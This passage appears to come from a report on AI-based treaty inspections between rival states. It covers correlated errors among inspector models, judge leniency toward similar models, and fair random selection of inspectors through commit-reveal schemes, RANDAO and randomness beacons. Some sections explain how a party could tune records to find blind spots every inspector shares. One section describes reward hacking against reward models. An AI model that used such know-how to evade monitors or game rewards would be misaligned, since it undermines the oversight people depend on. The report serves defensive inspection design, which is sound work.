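The models' errors still overlapped after these corrections. The strongest links were between close relatives such as Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, but several were between models from different companies. GPT-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet chose the same wrong answers significantly more often than the corrections could explain, and by the researchers' measure their link was about a third as strong as the one between the two Llama models. Kuai and colleagues suspect that shared training data, or training one model on another's output, may be responsible, but their method cannot identify the cause.

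### Lenient verdicts on familiar mistakes

X may also use AI models to write its records, and an inspector that makes the same mistakes as the writer is more likely to pass them. Similarly, in Xu and colleagues' hiring experiment, a model screening résumés favored those it had written. The effect also occurs when the writer and judge are different but similar models.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether answers from 39 models were right. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family as correct, and 67% of the answers from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the test, which has a key, the small model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges tended to give higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for the judged models' accuracy.

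Kuai and colleagues found the same tendency using only three judges. The more a judge shared a model's mistakes, the more likely it was to be wrong when it approved that model's answers, compared with its approvals in general. The researchers measured the overlap on biology and psychology questions, but it still correlated with this leniency at about 0.5 on law and business questions and about 0.45 on mathematics problems. So overlap in one subject gives some indication of leniency in another. X and Y can use this if they can't test their inspectors on real violations, but X can just as easily use it to pick a writing model whose mistakes the pool is likely to miss.

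Neither study proves that similarity causes the leniency. To show that, researchers would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, which Goel and colleagues call an open problem.

### How many inspectors is a pool worth?

Statisticians express overlap as an *effective pool size*, the number of fully independent models that would be worth as much as the actual ones. Give a model 1 for each violation it misses and 0 for each one it catches. Work out the correlation between these scores for every pair of models, and call the average r. If there are K models, the effective pool size is

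K / (1 + (K − 1)r).

The formula comes from averaging. If K independent errors each have variance σ², their average has variance σ²/K. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of the average rises to σ²(1 + (K − 1)r)/K. Only K/(1 + (K − 1)r) independent models would be needed to match that variance, and this number is the panel's effective size. Five models with r = 0.6 therefore count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent models. The effective size can never exceed 1/r, so adding more models soon stops helping.

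*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cautions that the formula applies directly to raw errors only when all the models' errors have the same variance. The formula also describes a panel whose verdicts the parties average, whereas a draw uses one model at a time. X and Y would learn more from knowing how likely one inspector is to miss what another has missed.

Suppose each model misses 10% of violations, and X commits a violation that it knows A misses. If r is the correlation between A's and B's misses, the chance that both miss a given violation is 0.1² + r × 0.1 × 0.9. Dividing by A's 10% miss rate gives the chance that B misses a violation A missed, 0.1 + 0.9r, so B catches it with probability 0.9(1 − r). The draw picks a model other than A 80% of the time, so X's chance of being caught is 0.8 × 0.9(1 − r), or 0.72(1 − r).

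| Average correlation r | Effective size of 5 models | Effective size of 20 models | B misses what A missed | The draw catches X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 10% | 72% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 28% | 58% |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 46% | 43% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 64% | 29% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 82% | 14% |

With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 4, the detection threshold is 0.2, so the draw deters this X if r is below about 0.72.

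Recent measurements are well below that. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on three language tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was between 0.33 and 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent ones. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, reports a correlation of 0.36 among 21 combinations of model and instructions, equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. If the inspectors in the pool had a correlation of 0.39, an X tuned only to A would face a detection chance of about 0.44, more than twice the threshold.

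Kohli's correlations may be higher than they would be on a task with clear right answers. He counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 people, but those people disagreed on many items, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. He estimates, however, that such differences between items explain at most about a third of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and what independent models would have achieved.

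Overlap also weakens the case for running the whole pool and taking a majority vote. Kohli's panel of nine was right 72.0% of the time on his main task, while nine independent models of the same quality would have been right about 94% of the time. The best single model was right 71.8% of the time on that task, and the best single model beat the panel on the other two. Even when all nine models gave the same answer on the main task, they were wrong 9% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which a majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate and the best single model was 90.5% accurate. The panel in *SynthAVE* beat each of its members, however, so voting can help on some tasks.

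Giving more weight to better models recovers some of the loss. Kuai and colleagues raised a three-model panel's accuracy from 84.7% to 88.1% by weighting each vote by the model's past accuracy. Also adjusting the weights for shared mistakes added only 0.1 percentage points.

Overlap has one advantage for a panel in which any single flag counts. If the models' false alarms coincide, the panel will wrongly flag an honest X less than 14% of the time, which is the rate for five independent models.

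### When X goes looking for shared blind spots

These correlations come from questions that researchers chose, but X would choose its own violations. However well the models handle an average violation, X needs only one kind that all of them miss, and it can search for one in advance.

The average correlation, r, is a poor guide to whether any violation gets past every model. Imagine two pools of five models in which every model misses 10% of violations and r is 0.4. In the first pool, about 4% of violations get past all five models, and the remaining misses are scattered independently. In the second, each missed violation gets past two or three models, and the rest always catch it. Both pools have an effective size of 1.9. If X keeps looking for violations that the first pool misses, it will eventually find one that the draw can never catch. With the second pool, even the violation that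 is hardest to catch has a 40% chance of being caught at each inspection.

With enough searching, X could beat even a pool of models with no correlation. If five independent models each miss 10% of violations, one violation in 100,000 gets past all of them. X would have a 95% chance of finding one after testing about 300,000 different ways to hide its training run. In the pool where 4% of violations get past every model, it would need only about 70. However, 300,000 rewordings of the same false log entry would probably succeed or fail together, and X may not have many truly different methods to try. Any method it finds also has to hide a training run worth the risk.

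For 98.4% of the questions in the Colombian law test, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer, which suggests that failures shared by every model may be rare on ordinary material. Some of those right answers may have been lucky guesses, since the questions were multiple choice. X would look for material like the other 1.6%, which all the models got wrong. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

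Tests on unaltered pictures would not have revealed the blind spots shared by the three networks in Sengupta and colleagues' digit experiment. Each network misread less than 2% of the pictures before the attack, but an attack designed to fool only one of them also fooled the other two on about 64%.

AI developers face a similar problem when they train a language model to score well with a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer. With enough training, the language model can learn to give answers that score well without being good. Researchers call this overoptimization or reward hacking, and it happens without anyone planning it because training reinforces whatever scores well. One defence is to use several reward models and count only the lowest score, so that an answer has to score well with all of them.

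*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) and *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but do not Eliminate Reward Hacking* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) both report that combining reward models helps, but the second reports that some reward hacking remains. Several reward models can block an answer that exploits a weakness in only one of them. If they all share a weakness, training can still find it. In the same way, X can find a weakness that all the inspectors share if it tunes its records to the whole pool.

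Before agreeing on a pool, X and Y could therefore try to fool the models deliberately, as well as calculating r from a standard test. Each side could have a team try to beat one model at a time and record how often the successful tricks also work on the other four. The teams could then try to beat all five at once. If they failed, a shared blind spot could still exist, but X and Y would have a better idea of how much effort it takes to find one.

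### Which differences between models help?

Choosing models from different developers reduces shared errors but doesn't eliminate them. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. If the same figures held for inspectors, drawing from five families instead of one would raise the chance of catching an X tuned to A from about 0.34 to 0.48. Kim and colleagues found a smaller difference. On the larger leaderboard, two models from the same company shared a wrong answer about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and the average for all pairs was 42%.

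Architecture, the basic design of the network, seems to matter less than one might expect. Sharing an architecture added about 8 points on the same leaderboard, but models with different architectures can still make the same mistakes. The same attack worked on all three digit-reading networks, although their structures had little in common. Goel and colleagues looked at language models built on Mamba, an alternative to the usual design, and concluded from a preliminary analysis that changing the architecture may not be enough to make mistakes more varied.

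If models acquire their blind spots from what they read, training them on different data is a more natural remedy, but there is little evidence for it. Sengupta and colleagues cite earlier work in which training networks on separate portions of a dataset did not seem to protect them from the same attacks. Networks probably learn much the same things from two halves of one dataset. Amich and colleagues gave each network its own transformed version of the training pictures and measured what share of successful attacks on one network also worked on another. That share fell from 52% to 40% at best, and only from 95% to 86% for one attack on colour photographs.

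They also found that attacks transferred less among four networks when only some of them were hardened against known attacks. When they hardened all four, the networks became more alike again and transfer rose. X and Y might likewise make their inspectors more alike if they trained all of them on one shared list of known tricks. Dividing the list among the inspectors, or letting each side train some of them on violations it has collected itself, could keep them more varied, but each inspector would then be weaker against the tricks it had not seen.

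Rewording the instructions does little to make the models' mistakes more varied. Kohli tried three versions of the instructions, changed how random the models' answers were, and asked the models to reason step by step, but the nine models still counted as only 2.0 to 2.5. *SynthAVE* likewise reports that a new prompt adds little compared with a new model family. In both studies, though, every version of the instructions set the same task. Assigning one inspector to the code and another to the purchase orders might produce more varied mistakes, because the inspectors would be looking at different evidence.

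A weaker model can be worth including if its mistakes are unusual. Accurate models tend to make similar mistakes, so a pool of the five highest scorers may have more blind spots shared by every model than a pool of four high scorers and one adequate model that makes different mistakes. The weaker model will miss more of the ordinary violations, so the parties would have to weigh that loss against the violations that only it catches.

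Checks that don't use a language model probably offer the greatest variety. Kohli's human annotators counted as 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models, so people's mistakes overlapped less. He did not report whether people catch what the models miss, which X and Y would most want to know before relying on human reviewers. A simple program could check whether the computing hours in X's logs add up to the total X declared, and whether the logged work matches the data centre's metered electricity use. Neither check would catch a violation that leaves the totals unchanged. But wording that makes five language models overlook a training run wouldn't change a meter's reading, so X would also have to tamper with the meter or use unmetered power.

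## How can rival parties make a random draw together?

However varied the pool is, the draw deters X only if X cannot steer it. If X could arrange to get model A every time, the other four models would not matter. Y may also want to steer the draw, toward whichever model is harshest on X. So neither state will accept a number that the other's computer produced out of sight.

Blum's *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (1981) poses the same problem with a divorced couple, Alice and Bob, who live in different cities and want to toss a coin to decide who gets the car. If Bob calls heads and Alice tosses the coin, she can tell him he lost even if it landed heads.

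In Blum's simplest solution, Alice picks a whole number x and feeds it into a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. She sends Bob the output. Bob guesses whether x is even or odd, and Alice then sends him x. Bob runs the function on x to check that it gives the output he already has. Alice can't switch to another number after hearing his guess, because the function never gives the same output for two numbers. Bob can't work out anything about x from the output, so he guesses right half the time.

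Blum doubted that anyone could find a function that hides even this much about x, so he also gave a version that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Bob multiplies two secret 80-digit primes and sends Alice the product, n. Alice picks a number, squares it, and sends Bob the remainder after dividing by n. Several numbers give the same remainder, half of one type and half of another, and anyone who sees a number can quickly tell its type. Bob guesses the type of Alice's number. More computing power would not help him, because the remainder fits both types equally well. Alice could cheat only by finding a number of the other type with the same remainder, which would require factoring n.

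### Sealing a number with a hash

Alice's first message is a *commitment*, a value that fixes her choice without revealing it. A good commitment is *hiding*, meaning Bob learns nothing about the choice until Alice opens it, and *binding*, meaning she can open it in only one way. No commitment can have both properties against an opponent with unlimited computing power. If the message fits several choices equally well, a powerful enough computer could find a valid opening for each. Blum's factoring version hides Alice's choice from any computer, but binds her only while she can't factor n.

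Today, a party would usually commit by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a standard program computes from any text. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint or to recover an unpredictable text from its fingerprint.

A number from 0 to 4 is easy to guess, though. If X hashed 3 by itself, Y could hash all five possible numbers and see which one matched. X therefore adds a long random string, called a *salt*, and hashes the number and the salt together. If the salt has 128 random bits, Y would have to try about 3.4 × 10³⁸ salts for each number. To open the commitment, X publishes the number and the salt, and Y recomputes the hash.

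### Drawing one model of five

To draw an inspector by *commit-reveal*, X and Y number the models from 0 for A to 4 for E. Each state picks a number from 0 to 4 and publishes a salted hash of it. Once both hashes are public and X has locked its records, both states reveal their numbers and salts. Suppose X picked 3 and Y picked 4. The sum is 7, which leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 5, so model C inspects X.

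The result is perfectly random even if only one of the two states picks its number at random. Suppose Y always picks 4. As X's number goes from 0 to 4, the result is 4, 0, 1, 2 and 3, so each model comes up once. The same is true for any other number Y picks. If X's numbers are equally likely, the models are too, provided that Y's number doesn't depend on X's. Hiding prevents Y from choosing its number to suit X's, and binding prevents Y from changing it afterwards. Each state therefore has to trust only its own dice. With ten contributors, one honest one is still enough, as long as everybody opens.

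The same method works for unequal odds. To draw A 40% of the time and B 60%, each state would pick a number from 0 to 99. They would then divide the sum by 100 and choose A if the remainder is from 0 to 39, or B if it is from 40 to 99.

The parties also have to guard against copying. *Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness* (Mell, Kelsey and Shook, 2017) describes a version that compares the two numbers bit by bit, giving 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ. If X could submit a copy of Y's commitment and then repeat Y's opening, every bit would match and the result would always be zero, which here means model A. X and Y can prevent this by each including their own name in the text they hash, because a copy of Y's commitment would then open to text containing Y's name.

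### The advantage of opening last

Over a network, one party has to open its number last, so it sees the result before anyone else. This is the *last-revealer problem*. Suppose Y has opened its 4 while X still holds its 3. X has tuned its records to model A, but it can see that opening its number will select model C. It can then "hit the reset button", as Mell and colleagues put it, by claiming that a system failure has destroyed its number.

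In a fair draw, X has a 20% chance of getting A. If the states redraw after the supposed failure and X has to accept the second result, its chance rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 36%. If X could keep forcing redraws, it would eventually get A.

The states might instead leave out any unopened number and use the rest. Suppose several states contribute to the draw, and three of them are allies of X that open last. Each ally can open its number or withhold it, so together they can choose among 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 results. The chance that at least one of the eight is A is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%.

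That figure assumes that the eight results are as unpredictable as eight separate draws, which is true if the parties hash all the opened numbers and salts together and take the remainder after dividing by 5. With simple addition, the allies can do better. If they commit to 1, 1 and 2, they can add any total from 0 to 4 by choosing which numbers to open, so they can get A every time. X alone would have a 40% chance of getting A under simple addition, because any number except 0 gives it two different models to choose from.

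The power to reject results also means that X needs to get past fewer models. The table shows the chance of catching X in one inspection, assuming as before that each model catches 90% of violations outside its blind spot:

| Models that the conduct passes | Fair draw | X can reject one result | X can choose among eight results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
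| 3 of 5 | 0.36 | 0.14 | under 0.001 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.18 | 0.04 | under 0.001 |

With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 4, inspections deter X if the chance of catching it is above 0.2. A fair draw deters X until it can pass inspection by four of the models. If X can reject one result and draw again, inspections stop deterring it once it can pass three. If it can choose among eight results, it needs to pass only A.

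### What Cleve proved

Blum foresaw that a party might quit because it disliked the result. He proposed a judge who would examine the signed messages and force both parties to finish. Rival states have no such judge, and Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that no exchange of messages between two parties can ensure that quitting gains nothing.

Cleve considered every procedure in which two parties exchange messages for r rounds and then each announce heads or tails. If one party quits early, the other still has to announce something, which Cleve calls its default output. The two parties' defaults are unrelated before the first message and have to agree by the end, so at least one message must bring the receiver's default closer to the sender's. The sender can look at its own default before sending that message. If the default is the result it wants, it sends the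 message and then quits. Otherwise, it quits without sending.

Suppose two honest parties would agree with probability ½ + ε after r rounds. Cleve averaged over 4r + 1 ways of quitting and showed that at least one of them shifts the honest party's result by ε/(4r + 1) or more. If honest parties always agree, ε is ½ and the shift is at least 1/(8r + 2). With one round, a cheat can therefore make the coin land their way at least 60% of the time. With 100 rounds, the guaranteed shift is only about 0.12 percentage points.

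The theorem is about coins, but it also rules out a perfectly fair draw from five models, because X and Y could turn such a draw into a fair coin toss. They would count A and B as heads and C and D as tails, and draw again if they got E. Adding more contributors does not help either if half of them may be dishonest. Beimel, Omri and Orlov note in *Protocols for Multiparty Coin Toss With Dishonest Majority* that the dishonest ones can still cause a bias of the order of 1/r.

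Cleve described a procedure that keeps the bias small. The parties toss r coins one after another and take the majority result. A party that refuses to reveal its part of one toss can change the balance by only one coin, and the other party tosses the remaining coins alone. The bias is of the order of 1/√r. With 10,000 tosses it would be around 1%, and computers could exchange that many messages quickly. Cryptographers later found two-party procedures with a bias of the order of 1/r, which is about as good as Cleve's theorem allows.

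The theorem also assumes that the parties can only exchange messages. They can get around it if most contributors are honest, if quitting carries a penalty, or if calculating the result takes so long that nobody can know it in time to quit.

### Deposits, backups and trustees

The simplest remedy is a deposit that a party loses if it fails to open. An Ethereum service called Randao used this method, according to Mell and colleagues. The deposit has to exceed what the party would gain from a second draw. Suppose X has tuned its records to A and locked them, then sees that the draw will pick C. Its average result is now −3.5, and a fresh draw would improve that to −2.6. The deposit has to exceed the difference of 0.9, which is nearly the whole gain from an undetected violation. If X can pass four models and the draw picks the fifth, a fresh draw would improve its average from −3.5 to +0.1.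 The deposit would then have to exceed 3.6, almost as much as the penalty for breaking the treaty. An honest state whose equipment failed would lose the same amount.

Mell and colleagues use what they call a *Merlin chain* to make real failures less likely and false claims of failure less believable. X hashes a secret value, then hashes the result, and repeats this to build a long chain. It publishes the last hash, then opens the earlier values in reverse order, one for each draw. Anyone can check a new value by hashing it to get the one opened before it, so each opening also commits X to its next number. X keeps the original secret in a separate safe place, from which it can recompute the whole chain after a breakdown. X can still refuse to open a value, but it can no longer plausibly blame a broken disk. But anyone who steals the original secret can compute every number X will contribute.

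*Threshold secret sharing* lets other parties recover X's number without X's help. Suppose X wants any two of three trustees to be able to recover its number, 3. X secretly picks another random number, say 2, and gives each trustee the remainder when 3 + 2t is divided by 5, using t = 1, 2 and 3. The trustees receive 0, 2 and 4. Any single remainder fits every possible secret equally well, but any two determine the line 3 + 2t and therefore the 3. With *verifiable* secret sharing, the trustees can also check that X gave them consistent shares. Y shares its number in the same way. Some public randomness services use the same principle to split a secret key among their operators.

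The difficulty is finding trustees. Two trustees working together can learn both numbers early and tell X or Y the result, and two who refuse to cooperate can block the recovery. Mell and colleagues describe one such scheme as trustworthy if k + 1 of its 3k participants are honest. For large k, that is little more than a third, which is hard to reconcile with Cleve's result. X and Y would do better to assume they need an honest majority.

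### Slow calculations and a random order

X can reject an unwelcome result only if it knows the result before its deadline to open. A *verifiable delay function* keeps X from finding out in time. The function takes a fixed number of steps that must be done one after another, so extra computers don't speed it up. It also produces a proof that others can check quickly. A common choice is to square a number over and over, keeping only the remainder after division by a large n. Each squaring needs the result of the one before.

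*RANDGENER* (Mondal, Rooparaghunath and Gupta, 2023) compares two ways to use such functions. In one, called Unicorn, everyone publishes a random number within a short period, and the slow function computes the result from all the numbers. If the period is five minutes and the calculation takes an hour, X can't know how its number will affect the result until long after the deadline. But everyone has to wait an hour for every draw.

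The Bicorn schemes need the slow calculation only if a party refuses to open its contribution. In a similar scheme by Mondal and colleagues, each party has its own n and keeps the prime factors secret. The factors give it a shortcut through the squarings, so it can open its contribution at once. If it refuses, the others reach the same value by the slow calculation. The scheme also penalizes parties that refuse and rewards those that do the calculation.

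X could still withhold its number and learn the result before Y does. It couldn't change the result, though, and if it has already locked its records, it can't use the early knowledge to adjust them. A greater risk is that X has much faster hardware than anyone realises. If the deadline is five minutes and the calculation should take an hour, X's hardware would need to be twelve times as fast as assumed.

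In *Commit-Reveal²*, Lee and Gee (2025) try to stop a cheat from choosing to reveal their secret number last. Each party hashes its secret number, hashes the result again, and publishes the second hash. Everyone then reveals their first hash. A calculation on all the first hashes sets the order in which the parties must reveal their secret numbers. With three participants, the cheaper version cost about $4.46 a draw in Ethereum fees at late-2024 prices.

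Somebody still has to open last. With two states, X would be last half the time, so its chance of getting A would be halfway between 20% and 36%, or 28%. With ten contributors, that chance would be 21.6%. X might also wait until everyone else had revealed their first hashes, work out the order, and refuse to continue if it didn't like its place. Lee and Gee require a deposit to discourage such behaviour, but leave formal security proofs and a full economic analysis to future work.

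### Let refusal bring in the whole pool

X and Y are choosing an inspector, not just tossing a coin, so they could also agree that if X refuses to open, all five models will inspect its records and any single flag will count. This suggestion follows from the reasoning above, but it is not an established protocol and would need testing.

Under this rule, refusing cannot lower X's chance of being caught. The five models include the one X is trying to avoid, so together they catch at least as much as that model would alone. If X's conduct passes A, B, C and D, and the draw picks E, its chance of being caught is 90% whether it opens or refuses. If its conduct passes only A, refusing raises that chance from 90% to 99.99%. The rule would fail if the panel needed three flags, because X could refuse whenever its conduct passed three models.

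Y must not be able to trigger the full panel by refusing to open its number. The states can prevent this by having Y always open first. At that point Y doesn't know X's number, so it can't tell which model it would be rejecting. If Y refuses, they start again with new numbers, which only delays an inspection that Y presumably wants. Both states should sign their messages, as in Blum's protocol, so that X can't refuse to open and then blame Y.

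If an honest X really loses its number, its chance of a false accusation rises from 3% to 14% with the false-alarm rates assumed earlier, and the inspection takes five times as much computation. X can make such losses rare by keeping good backups.

### Ethereum's RANDAO

Ethereum, a large public blockchain, runs a joint random draw every few minutes. Its participants, called validators, put up a deposit, or stake, for the right to add blocks of transactions. Ethereum divides time into slots of 12 seconds, and 32 slots make an epoch. It uses a random value called RANDAO to choose which validator may propose a block in each slot. Validators earn money for the blocks they add, so the draw affects their income.

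Each validator updates the value when it proposes a block. It signs the epoch number with its private key, and the software hashes the signature and mixes the hash into the running value. A key has only one valid signature for each epoch, so a validator can't try out different contributions. It can only publish its block or skip its turn. The value at the end of an epoch sets the proposers for the epoch after next.

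Someone who controls the last slot of an epoch can therefore choose between two values. Someone who controls the last two slots has four choices: publish both blocks, only the first, only the second, or neither. Controlling the last k slots gives 2^k choices, each with a different set of future proposers. An earlier slot gives no such power if an honest validator comes after it, because nobody else can predict that validator's signature. The manipulator loses the reward for every block it skips.

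Alpturer and Weinberg (2024) calculated the manipulator's best possible strategy. They treated the problem as a game repeated every epoch and showed that the manipulator needs to track only how many slots it holds at the end of an epoch. These slots are valuable because they allow more manipulation later. For a manipulator with 20% of the stake, holding the last slot is worth about 0.9 of a block in future gains, and holding the last two is worth about 1.7 blocks.

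Even so, the gains are small. With perfect play, a manipulator with 5% of the stake gets 5.048% of the slots, one with 10% gets 10.19%, and one with 20% gets 20.68%. At 10%, a manipulator controls the last slot in only about one epoch in ten. It can also expect only about three blocks per epoch, so each block it skips gives up a large share of them. Alpturer and Weinberg also looked for signs of manipulation in about 125,000 epochs. Validators missed 0.95% of blocks on average, and they did not miss noticeably more at the end of the epoch, where a manipulator would skip them.

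These calculations assume that every block is equally valuable. Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg (2026) drop that assumption in *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV*. MEV, or maximal extractable value, is the extra profit a proposer can make by choosing which transactions go into a block and in what order. Some of this profit may pass to the next proposer if a block is missing, which makes skipping cheaper. Other profits may require control of several consecutive blocks, which might, for example, let someone distort a price that automated loans depend on.

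The table, worked out from their results, shows how much more the best manipulator earns than an honest validator with the same stake. In the middle column, 40% of the reward for a skipped block passes to the next one. In the last, a run of five or more blocks earns a bonus worth ten blocks:

| Share of stake | All blocks equal | 40% passes on | Bonus for five in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
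| 20% | 3.4% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| 30% | 4.8% | about 5% | 10–11% |

The bonus is an illustration, not an estimate of real profits, and Alpturer and colleagues note that there is little sign of systematic multi-block profits on Ethereum today. But their model may understate the danger, because the manipulator plans the whole epoch in advance and can't adjust to the blocks it sees.

They examined two remedies, longer epochs and fines for skipped slots. Longer epochs reduce the gain from manipulation under every reward scheme they tried, but don't remove it. The fine applies to skipping any of the last eight slots that the manipulator holds at the end of an epoch. It rises with the number skipped and is highest for the final slot. Missing only the last slot costs eight times as much as missing only the eighth from the end. For stakes between 5% and 10%, they found fines large enough to make honest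 behaviour almost as profitable as the best manipulation. The fines have to be larger where manipulation is more profitable. Small independent validators, who miss 1% to 2% of their slots by accident, would pay much less than under a flat fine, because few of their misses fall at the end of an epoch.

X and Y's own draw would probably be easier to exploit than RANDAO. In RANDAO, a validator with a tenth of the stake is rarely the last to reveal, loses income whenever it skips its turn, and usually gains only a few extra blocks. X is one of two contributors, so it may open last in half of the draws or in all of them. X loses nothing by refusing to open unless the treaty sets a penalty, and a single favourable draw could let it hide an entire training run.

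## What does a public source of randomness add?

X and Y can avoid the last-revealer problem by using a random number that neither state supplies, because neither then has a number to withhold. They could agree, for example, to use a number that an outside service will publish at noon next Tuesday. Such a service, called a *randomness beacon*, publishes fresh random values on a schedule for anyone to read.

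The computer scientist Michael Rabin proposed the idea in *Transaction protection by beacons* (1983). He wanted to let people who don't trust each other sign contracts and exchange secrets by electronic mail. This is provably impossible without a trusted intermediary, but a beacon that emits random integers leaves only a small chance that one party cheats the other. A beacon also gets around Cleve's theorem, because the random number comes from outside the two parties, but X and Y then have to trust whoever runs the beacon.

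For inspections, the beacon's values have to be unpredictable, or X could tune its records to the chosen model before locking them. They also have to be unbiased, so that nobody can make one model come up more often than the others. The beacon has to be available on the day, or X could delay an inspection by knocking it offline. Anyone should be able to verify what the beacon published and when. Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues (2019), in *A Reference for Randomness Beacons*, warn that an attacker might try to change an old value or show different users different values for the same moment.

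### What an insider can do

Hot Lotto was an American lottery that picked its winning numbers by computer. The news site Verdict reports that Eddie Tipton, the information security director of the association that ran it, rigged the random number generator with hidden software to win the jackpot.

Players saw only the winning numbers, and in a fair draw any set of numbers is as likely as any other. Even statistical tests on years of results can miss this kind of fraud. Kelsey and colleagues describe how a corrupt program inside a beacon could encrypt the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a secret key and publish the results as random values. The values would look random to anyone without the key, but an accomplice who had it could calculate them all in advance.

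### One operator: the NIST beacon

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a prototype randomness beacon in 2013. The cryptographer Ron Rivest had pointed out that public random numbers would be useful for auditing voting machines. The current version publishes 512 random bits every 60 seconds, according to NIST. Each value comes with a number, a time stamp, a signature and a hash of the previous value. If NIST changed an old value, the later hashes would no longer match. Extra links between distant values let a user connect two values published 50 years apart by checking fewer than 200 values.

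The project's aims closely fit the needs of X and Y. NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* lists the goal of preventing auditors from biasing selections "(or being accused of it)" and those they audit from knowing the selections in advance.

But users have to trust that the values are random, because the signature proves only that NIST published them. NIST combines at least two random number generators, one of them based on detecting photons, but outsiders can't confirm that the published values come from them. A corrupt program could also prepare many candidate values and publish one that produces a chosen result. Kelsey and colleagues calculate that if the signing device can make about a million signatures a minute, the program could find a value with a one-in-a-million property. To make a draw from five models select model A, it would need only about five tries.

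They suggest limiting how fast the device can sign and regularly adding outside values that nobody could have known earlier, so that the operator can't compute far ahead. These measures would hinder an intruder but would hardly satisfy a rival of the United States, because NIST is a US government agency.

NIST still describes its beacon as a beta version and a "work in progress" on a web page last updated in February 2025. The technical reference is still a draft, although NIST planned to publish the final version in 2022. The League of Entropy claims on its website that the NIST beacon became less reliable because maintenance fell behind, but the League runs a competing beacon.

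### Many operators: drand

Cloudflare, Protocol Labs, Kudelski Security, the Swiss university EPFL and the University of Chile founded the League of Entropy to run a randomness beacon, drand, together. Cloudflare's *League of Entropy* explains that an attacker needs to take over only one party to tamper with a beacon that has a single operator.

The drand operators share a private key much as the trustees shared X's secret number in the previous section. Each operator holds one share, and nobody holds the whole key. For each round, the operators sign the round number with their shares. Once enough have signed, their partial signatures combine into a full signature, and a hash of that signature is the round's random value. Each round has only one valid signature, so the operators can fail to publish the value but can't choose a different one.

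Since 2023, drand has run a network called quicknet that publishes a value every three seconds. At quicknet's launch, drand gave the threshold as 12 of 22 operators. Any 12 operators acting together could reconstruct the key and calculate every future value, and outsiders might never notice. The colluding operators couldn't change any value, however, because the key and the round number determine it. Any 11 operators could halt the beacon by going offline. A higher threshold would make secret collusion harder, but a smaller group could then halt the beacon.

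Quicknet was still running in August 2025, according to drand's *Verifying the quicknet beacons on Ethereum*. At the end of February 2026, League of Entropy's *DRAND network status* showed 100% uptime over the previous 90 days, although it listed only one operator individually, Protocol Labs. A grant page on the funding site Karma lists plans to maintain the network and renew the operators' key shares through the end of 2026.

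The League now has 15 member organisations, according to drand's undated page *Join us as a partner!*. X and Y would need to know where these organisations are based, because a government could pressure the operators in its own country. A flaw in their shared software could also affect all of them at once.

### Entangled photons and intertwined records

The Colorado University Randomness Beacon (CURBy), built by NIST and the University of Colorado Boulder, gets its numbers from a physics experiment. A laser creates pairs of entangled photons, and optical fibres carry one photon from each pair to each of two stations about 110 metres apart. Each station randomly chooses one of two ways to measure its photon and records the result before information about the other station's choice could reach it, even at the speed of light.

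Over millions of trials, the two stations' results are more closely related than they could be if the photons had carried fixed answers from the start. This experiment, called a Bell test, shows that nobody could have known all the results in advance, not even the people who built the equipment, so the encrypted-counter trick would fail. According to *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues, 2024), this guarantee assumes that nothing can signal faster than light, that the choice of measurement is independent of the measuring devices, and that the timing and distance measurements are accurate. Users also have to trust the equipment that records the results.

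Three parties produce each value. The university first publishes the settings it will use to analyse the data. NIST then runs the experiment for about a minute, passes the results to the university privately, and publishes a hash of them. The university commits to using the next drand value as a seed, waits for it, and uses it to turn the raw results into 512 random bits. Everything except the seed is fixed before anyone should know the seed, so no single party controls the output.

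Each party keeps its records in a hash chain and includes hashes from the other parties' chains. To change an old record without detection, a party would have to rewrite the other chains as well as its own.

In its first 40 days, CURBy produced a value in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts, or 99.7%. Software errors in the timing equipment caused most of the failures. A value usually took three and a half to five and a half minutes. The experiment ran for about 17 hours a day because the detectors' cooling system had to be reset, and a request made during the break took about seven hours. That delay would hardly matter for an inspection that X and Y had planned weeks earlier.

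Whether the three parties are independent matters more. The university's computers run four of the five main hash chains, and several of the researchers are affiliated with both NIST and the university, so a rival of the United States would probably treat the two as one party. In June 2025, NIST described CURBy as a free public service that broadcasts random numbers daily.

| Beacon | New values | Whom users have to trust | Latest public status |
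|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Every minute | NIST | Online as a beta version, February 2025 |
| drand quicknet | Every three seconds | Enough operators not to collude (12 of 22 could in 2023) | Running, February 2026 |
| CURBy | On request, usually within six minutes | The recording equipment, and the three parties not to collude | Running, June 2025 |

### Combining beacons

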